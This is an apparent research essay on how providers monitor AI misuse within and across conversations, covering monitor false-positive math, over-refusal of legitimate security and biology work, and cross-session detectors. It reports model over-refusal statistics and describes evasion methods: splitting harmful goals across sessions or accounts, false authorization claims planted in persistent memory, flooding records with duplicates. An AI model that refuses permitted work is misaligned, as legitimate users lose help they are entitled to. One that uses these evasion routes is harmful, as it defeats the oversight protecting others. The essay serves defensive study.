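To test how monitors respond when no harm follows, the team copied 548 of the split-goal attacks up to the point where the agent first commits to harm, then had the agent refuse instead. Monitors that rate the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations on most models. The monitor that rates intent flagged 82 to 99% on nine of the ten models that ran it.

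In conversations where the agent ended up refusing, the monitors that rate actions almost never flagged the refusal itself, with the exception of one very small model. They raised their alarms earlier, during the preparation, when nobody could have known that the agent would refuse. They raised the same early alarms in the attacks. Pramod and colleagues conclude that monitors do not understand refusals, but for the monitors that rate actions, their figures suggest that the alarms in these conversations came from flagging the preparation.

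The conclusion applies better to the monitor that rates intent. On most models, it gave the refusal a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10, presumably because a refusal that mentions fraud seems to confirm that the user intended fraud. But on Gemma 4, the refusal set off the first alarm in only about 8% of the conversations, and in 88% the monitor had already raised one before the refusal.

It is debatable whether an alarm on a refused request is a mistake. The user did ask for something harmful, and a provider may want to know about it. But if the alarm is meant to block harm, it takes up a reviewer's time and achieves nothing, because the model was about to refuse anyway.

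The experiment also suggests how often honest users might be flagged, because up to the refusal, the conversation could belong to someone who prepares the same material for a good reason and then stops. On Gemma 4, the monitor that rates actions with the full history flagged 47% of these conversations, compared with the 10% the team allowed on ordinary tasks. The figure for honest users may be lower, because the model that wrote the preparation knew about the harmful goal.

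### One harmful conversation in 10,000

Even a false-positive rate of 10% would be far too high for a service where attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has the 82.3% recall and 16.6% false-positive rate that Shen and colleagues measured for TurnGate. In a million conversations, it would catch 82 of the 100 attacks and flag about 166,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 2,000 would be correct.

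In general, if a share π of conversations is harmful, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*P* = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

Solving for *F* gives the highest false-positive rate that an operator can accept for a chosen *P*:

*F* = π*R*(1 − *P*) / ((1 − π)*P*).

For one in ten alarms to be true, *P* is 0.1, and the false-positive rate has to be 0.074% or lower, which is less than one two-hundredth of TurnGate's rate. This result depends heavily on the share of harmful conversations, which is invented for the example.

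| Harmful conversations | True alarms at a false-positive rate of 16.6% | False-positive rate needed for one true alarm in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 21 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 0.74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.074% |

Better recall would hardly help. In the last row, even a monitor that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of 0.09% or lower.

TurnGate's false-positive rate should be much lower on ordinary traffic, which is mostly questions about things like cooking, homework or code, because the 16.6% rate is for hard negatives. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guard models, reports the share of harmful prompts blocked minus the share of harmless prompts blocked for three guards. The differences were 22, 71 and 23 percentage points when the harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, and 87, 80 and 85 points when they were ordinary. If the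 harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, as they seem to have been, the false-positive rates were 65, 9 and 62 points lower on the ordinary prompts. The study used single prompts, about 100 of each kind, so the exact figures may not carry over to conversations.

Even a small share of difficult conversations can produce all the false positives a monitor is allowed. If 1% of harmless users resemble the hard negatives and the monitor flags no other harmless users, the overall false-positive rate is 0.166%, and one alarm in 21 is true. For one alarm in ten to be true, difficult conversations would have to make up less than 0.45% of harmless traffic.

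Ordinary traffic can also be harder to classify than the harmless conversations in a test, as the gap between invented and real conversations in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* showed. An operator therefore has to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.074%, it would need about 4,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. Pramod and colleagues had 525 for testing the split-goal monitors. Their monitors could not have come close to that rate anyway. When the cap on the false-positive rate was lowered from 10% to 2%, the three main monitors on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold in five of six tests, because they gave too many harmless transcripts the highest possible score.

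Rates near the target are achievable for a narrow range of topics. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of live traffic, which limited their use, while the newer system flagged 0.05%. If these were false-positive rates, with the same recall and share of attacks as in the example, about one alarm in 47 would be true for the earlier system and one in seven for the newer one. Both systems screen only for help with weapons of mass destruction, where real attacks are probably rarer than one in 10,000, so the actual shares of true alarms may well be lower. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* also describes the earlier system's refusals as a share of harmless queries. The share of conversations with at least one wrong refusal would be higher, since false alarms add up over a conversation.

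The newer system checks traffic in two stages. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Together, the two stages can reach a very low false-positive rate even if neither could do so alone. If the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the classifier wrongly confirms 1.5% of those, the combined rate is 0.075%. However, the system catches an attack only if both stages flag it. A combined recall of about 82% could come from a probe that catches 95% of attacks and a classifier that catches 87% of those it receives.

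### What harmless users lose

Wrong refusals matter most to people whose legitimate work sounds like an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. AI models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about securing a system. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

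The three models in that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are now old. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, and they detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this kind of search can overcount or undercount refusals. For GPT-5 mini, the search gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from AI judges. For Claude Opus 5, it gave 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges.

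Newer models still refuse harmless specialist requests, but some do so far less than others. In tests for *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposed system for screening biological designs, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. A provider can therefore sometimes avoid most refusals of harmless requests while still refusing nearly as many dangerous ones.

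All these figures are for single requests. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures how often professionals are wrongly refused or blocked over a whole conversation. Longer conversations could make the problem worse, because each turn is another chance for a false alarm, or they could reduce it, because the user can explain the request.

The evidence on whether explaining helps is mixed. In the competition data, 21.8% of requests in which the student claimed to be authorized were refused, against 11.6% of the rest. When the team removed the claim and kept the task, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the gap is probably not just due to students mentioning authorization mainly when a request sounded dangerous. The published rates imply that only about 135 requests contained the claim, so the drop is roughly 11 refusals. Attackers often make the same claim, which may be why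 it did not help.

In *Useless but Safe?*, which simulated 5,970 conversations with honest users, models gave more of the information users needed when users explained why they wanted it. Depending on the model, the first reply contained 10.5% to 37.6% of that information when the user gave no reason, and 25.1% to 72.1% when the first message included one. When users explained themselves over several turns instead, 13 of the 14 models gave more information than when the reason came at the start, though part of that gain may come from counting several replies instead of one. Describing what the information is for also shows the model how to answer safely, which a bare claim of authority does not.

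An honest user can recover in this way only if the conversation continues, which a monitor prevents if it ends the conversation at the first alarm. Monitors may also account for many of the wrong refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* tested Claude Opus 5 on a collection of harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse fewer harmless prompts would therefore not prevent nearly three quarters of these wrong refusals.

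Refusals can also affect people beyond the moment they occur. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about refusals when people seek emotional support from a model, and interviewed 16 people in more depth. The interviews showed harm arising at several stages, from what users expected beforehand to how they coped afterwards. But the survey participants rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term ones, so some refusals may do a user good. Only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal, too few to say how common harm or benefit is.

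Testing monitors on honest professionals would require harmless conversations that become more sensitive from turn to turn. *TRACE* produces such conversations for training by taking a harmless prompt on a sensitive topic and having a model write up to three earlier exchanges that lead up to it. Real conversations from people such as security staff or toxicologists would be better, because they would show whether these users explain, rephrase or give up after a false alarm.

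## Linking evidence across conversations and accounts

Most of the monitors described so far analyze each conversation separately. If a user asks for help with one part of a harmful goal on Monday and another part in a new conversation on Thursday, such a monitor cannot compare the two requests. To detect the pattern, the provider has to keep information from the first conversation and connect it to the second.

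In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from this separation. They had an expert divide two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into steps, and tried the steps on nine models. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half the components on a checklist. When the steps came in a single message, 18.7% of attempts succeeded. The rate rose to 26% when the steps came one after another in the same conversation, and to 37.4% when each step had its own conversation.

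Refusals also caused fewer of the failures when the steps were separate. But a simulated attacker kept working on each separate step until it was complete, so some of the increase may come from extra tries. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not noticeably more vulnerable when the steps were separate.

### What the provider has to keep

The simplest record is a count of each account's past alarms and refusals. It takes up little space and reveals little about the user, but someone who carefully divides a harmful goal into parts may trigger neither. Keeping scores that fall below the alarm threshold preserves weaker evidence, but the provider needs some of the content to tell whether two requests serve the same goal. A full history contains everything, but rereading it takes a lot of computation and keeping it is intrusive. A summary may omit a detail that only becomes important in a later conversation.

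Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a defence that scores every message a user sends, in any conversation, and keeps the 30 most suspicious. A language model then judges those messages together. A simpler version that kept the most recent messages failed when attackers mixed in many harmless ones, because these pushed the harmful ones out of the record.

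With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUROC was 0.71 for single messages and 0.86 for the stored messages. With a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on such attacks, the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.86 would mean catching about 21% of attackers at a false-positive rate of 1%. Judging a user by 30 messages is also easier than judging one message, so a fairer comparison would combine each user's single-message scores.

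Most alarms were wrong even with the stored messages. When one in 100 of an attacker's messages was harmful and the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of attacks, 13% of the alarms were right, compared with 1.5% when each message was judged alone. The paper calls the other 87% a false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of harmless inputs that are flagged, not the share of alarms that are wrong. The harmless questions in this test were hard negatives, meaning they were easy to mistake for harmful ones, so ordinary users should cause fewer false alarms.

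*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) also supports keeping a short, ranked record. When attacks were reworded to avoid detection, recall collapsed both for a judge that saw one session at a time and for a model that read the entire log. Recall fell less for a model that read a limited selection of the most surprising messages.

Isak and Dressman object that a ranking by suspicion can discard a part that looks harmless but turns out to be essential. Their own detector, Magnet, keeps an inventory instead. Experts first list the components of each known attack. After every session, a model reads the AI's replies and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). If *v*ⱼ is the list of marks for session *j*, the user's inventory is

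*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ,

where ∨ means that a component is marked 1 if it appeared in at least one session. The detector flags the user once the inventory covers a set share of any attack on the experts' list.

The published percentages fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 other cases, which gives the counts in the last two columns.

| What the detector judges | Recall | Attacks caught | Other cases flagged |
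|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 75 | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 121 | 7 |
| Inventory of components | 75.0% | 126 | 6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from connecting the sessions at all. The inventory caught only five more attacks than the ranked messages, a difference that could be chance. When an attacker flooded the ranked list with 25 copies of the same messages, its recall fell from 59% to 43%. An operator could probably prevent much of this by deleting duplicates. Some of the "other cases" were failed attacks, so a few of the flags may have been justified. The inventory also had an advantage because experts had already listed the kinds of attack in the test. It would miss an attack that nobody had listed.

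If a provider keeps a permanent inventory of the attack components seen in each account, honest users with long histories are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose an attack has four components, the provider flags an account once it has three of them, and each session of an honest web developer has an independent 2% chance of containing each component. The chance that the developer is flagged is about 2% after 10 sessions and 91% after 100. Letting old entries expire would prevent this, but it would also help an attacker who spreads the components over a long period.

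### From a flagged turn to a ban

Suppose a provider blocks a conversation when its score reaches 0.8, and an ordinary conversation scores 0.1. After each conversation, the provider stores the score, a short summary and any flagged turns or refusals. It also adds the conversation's score, minus 0.1, to an account score, so ordinary use adds nothing. The account score halves every 30 days, like a slower version of the fading sum described earlier.

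In this invented case, the user from the bank example divides the fraud between conversations.

| Day | Topic | Conversation score | Account score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout of a bank's notices | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 4 | A web form for bank customers | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 9 | Homework | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 15 | Sending messages to a long list of people | 0.6 | 1.10 |

On day 4, the monitor flags the turn in which the user asks for the form, but the conversation's score stays below 0.8 and the conversation continues. No later conversation scores as high as 0.8. On day 15, the account score passes 1, the threshold for a review.

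A second model now reads the stored summaries and flagged turns together and checks whether they fit a known kind of fraud. If they do, a human reviewer reads the conversations and decides whether to clear, restrict or ban the account. The score alone shouldn't lead to a ban, because a contractor who builds a bank's website could have the same record. The reviewer might ask the user about the work before deciding.

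If the reviewer clears the account, the provider has to lower the score or record the explanation. Otherwise, the account would still be above the threshold the next day and could go back to review.

The review can also come too late. If the provider calculates the account score only after the conversation on day 15, the user already has the last part. To prevent this, the provider could run the combined check before sending a reply whenever the account score is already high.

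### When the attacker uses several accounts

If the user had moved the conversation to a second account on day 4, the two account scores would have peaked at 0.72 and 0.50, and neither account would have gone to review. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices or network addresses. These links can be wrong, because thousands of unrelated people may share a university's network address.

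The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups conversations by content instead of by user. It gives each new request a suspicion score and turns the request and its context into a vector. It compares this vector with the centre of each existing group and adds the request to the most similar group, or starts a new group if none is similar enough. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries. When their combined score is high enough, or when a new request is suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related entries together and decides whether to refuse the request. The monitor noticeably delays only about 1% of traffic.

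The team hid cyberattacks divided between accounts in simulated traffic with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

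Grouping helped in both cases, although both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, so the attacker may already have received some of the parts. In the team's example of 27,200 harmless conversations at 100 to 1, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 wrong refusals. Attacks are probably rarer on a real service, so an even smaller share of alarms would be correct.

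Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that parts of a task that were worded differently could end up in separate groups, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the record too long and caused false alarms. The team changed the monitor to search several related groups and delete duplicates, but acknowledges that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

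The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused similar versions of them under different user names. Grouping similar messages across accounts could count against an honest user whose questions resemble those of strangers.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* shows how some real attackers use AI models. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected logs from attackers' machines that ran coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

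Talos calls the collection significant but gives no total number of attackers or conversations. The cases it describes range from two very long sessions to 64 sessions. The sample excludes attackers careful enough to leave no exposed logs and probably underrepresents people who use a chat website instead of a coding assistant.

Talos concludes that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Attackers often needed only to claim that they owned the target or had permission to test it. Some put such claims in persistent memory or instruction files, so the claims also applied to later sessions. When a model refused, some attackers argued with it or repeated their claim, and one switched to a model without safeguards. But some refusals held, and in several cases models asked for proof of permission or refused to go beyond harmless checks.

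One attacker had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. As in the bank example, the repeated refusals came only after the turn that enabled harm, in this case the delivery of the basic tool. An account record of those refusals could still have limited the damage by alerting a reviewer before the model did more work on the tool.

Talos lists splitting tasks across sessions and files as one of several effective methods, but doesn't report how often attackers used it. Mascellino (2026) puts splitting in the headline of a news report on the study, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, but Talos names claims of ownership as one of the most common methods.

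In the clearest example of splitting, a toolkit divided its attacks among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted, but it had no undivided version of the same attacks for comparison, so the models might have complied even if the attacks had not been split. Logs from an attacker's machine are also unlikely to show whether the provider had flagged the account.

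### What providers say they do

OpenAI describes several of the steps in the worked case. According to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, monitors across OpenAI's products block replies that look unsafe. A block starts an automated review, followed by a human one when needed, and misuse can lead to a suspension. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* says that trying to get around safety filters can lead to a warning.

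OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that reviewers consider the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. After a serious violation, OpenAI may ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

These statements show that OpenAI looks beyond a single conversation once something has triggered a review, but not that its automated systems combine weak evidence from conversations that triggered no review. That is the step that catches the user in the worked case.

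Reports of actual bans show the same kind of enforcement. Digital Trends, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that OpenAI banned accounts after hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers an OpenAI report on banned accounts, some of which had used ChatGPT and other tools to commit cybercrimes while posing as law firms or a dating agency. In one case, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* treats several accounts as a single network that wrote political posts and sought code for collecting personal data from social media. Threat reports cover only the cases a company found and chose to publish, so they can't show how many it missed.

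Anthropic's newer classifiers, described earlier, judge a reply in the context of its conversation, but that doesn't mean they connect separate conversations. Anthropic has connected them in at least one investigation. Brown and colleagues (2026) report that attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and divided the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, and Brown and colleagues (2025) add that it banned the accounts involved. The idea that an automated monitor connected the sessions is an inference, not a documented fact.

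Outside tests of whether a provider links evidence across sessions can also mislead. *The Violation State* (2026) ran 30 ChatGPT sessions that involved policy violations and found no sign that the account was treated differently afterwards. It suggests that ChatGPT's safeguards work only within a session. OpenAI's description of its reviews contradicts this as a general claim, and the paper acknowledges that account-level checks may run too slowly for the test to detect. The violations may also have been too minor to prompt visible action.

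### Storage, privacy and wrong bans

A provider can connect only the records it still has. If the provider in the worked case deleted everything after 10 days, the account score on day 15 would be 0.50 instead of 1.10, and no review would follow. Keeping records longer lets a provider catch slower attacks, but it also means storing more conversations about people's health, work and private lives, which a leak or a curious employee could expose.

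The provider could reduce this risk by deleting the text early and keeping only scores or an inventory, but that would leave a reviewer with little evidence to check and the user with little to dispute. An inventory is also sensitive, since a leaked entry recording that someone has obtained part of a weapon could do serious harm. Keeping text only from flagged conversations protects most users, but it loses the harmless-looking parts needed to recognize a goal split across conversations.

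An attacker can keep some evidence from a provider by asking different companies for different parts of a task, or by using a model on their own computer for the most suspicious parts. The 2025 study by Brown and colleagues assumes that a weaker local model divides the goal and later combines the answers. The provider of the stronger model then receives only the separate questions, so even a complete account history contains neither the goal nor the finished result. Companies could connect more of the parts by sharing alerts, but one company's mistake could then lock a user out of several services.

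Shared accounts cause the opposite problem, because they combine evidence from people who work independently. Under the rule in the worked case, a security trainer who has one conversation with a score of 0.4 every 30 days never reaches an account score above 0.6. If two such trainers share an account, its score eventually passes 1, and both come under review for work that would have been acceptable from either alone.

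Specialists risk being wrongly flagged even when they use their own accounts. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A wrong refusal delays one task, but a record built up over months of similar work could lead to a researcher losing the account.

Unverified complaints suggest how much users can lose from a wrong ban. In *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user says that a ban linked to their company's account also ended their personal subscription. In *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, a user claims to have lost access to more than two years of work and to prepaid credit, even after OpenAI had recognized its mistake.

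Human review reduces such mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. If 0.1% of a million harmless accounts reach a reviewer, and reviewers wrongly ban 2% of those, 20 honest people lose their accounts. A provider can limit the damage by first restricting only the kind of request that caused concern, and by letting banned users download their work while they appeal.
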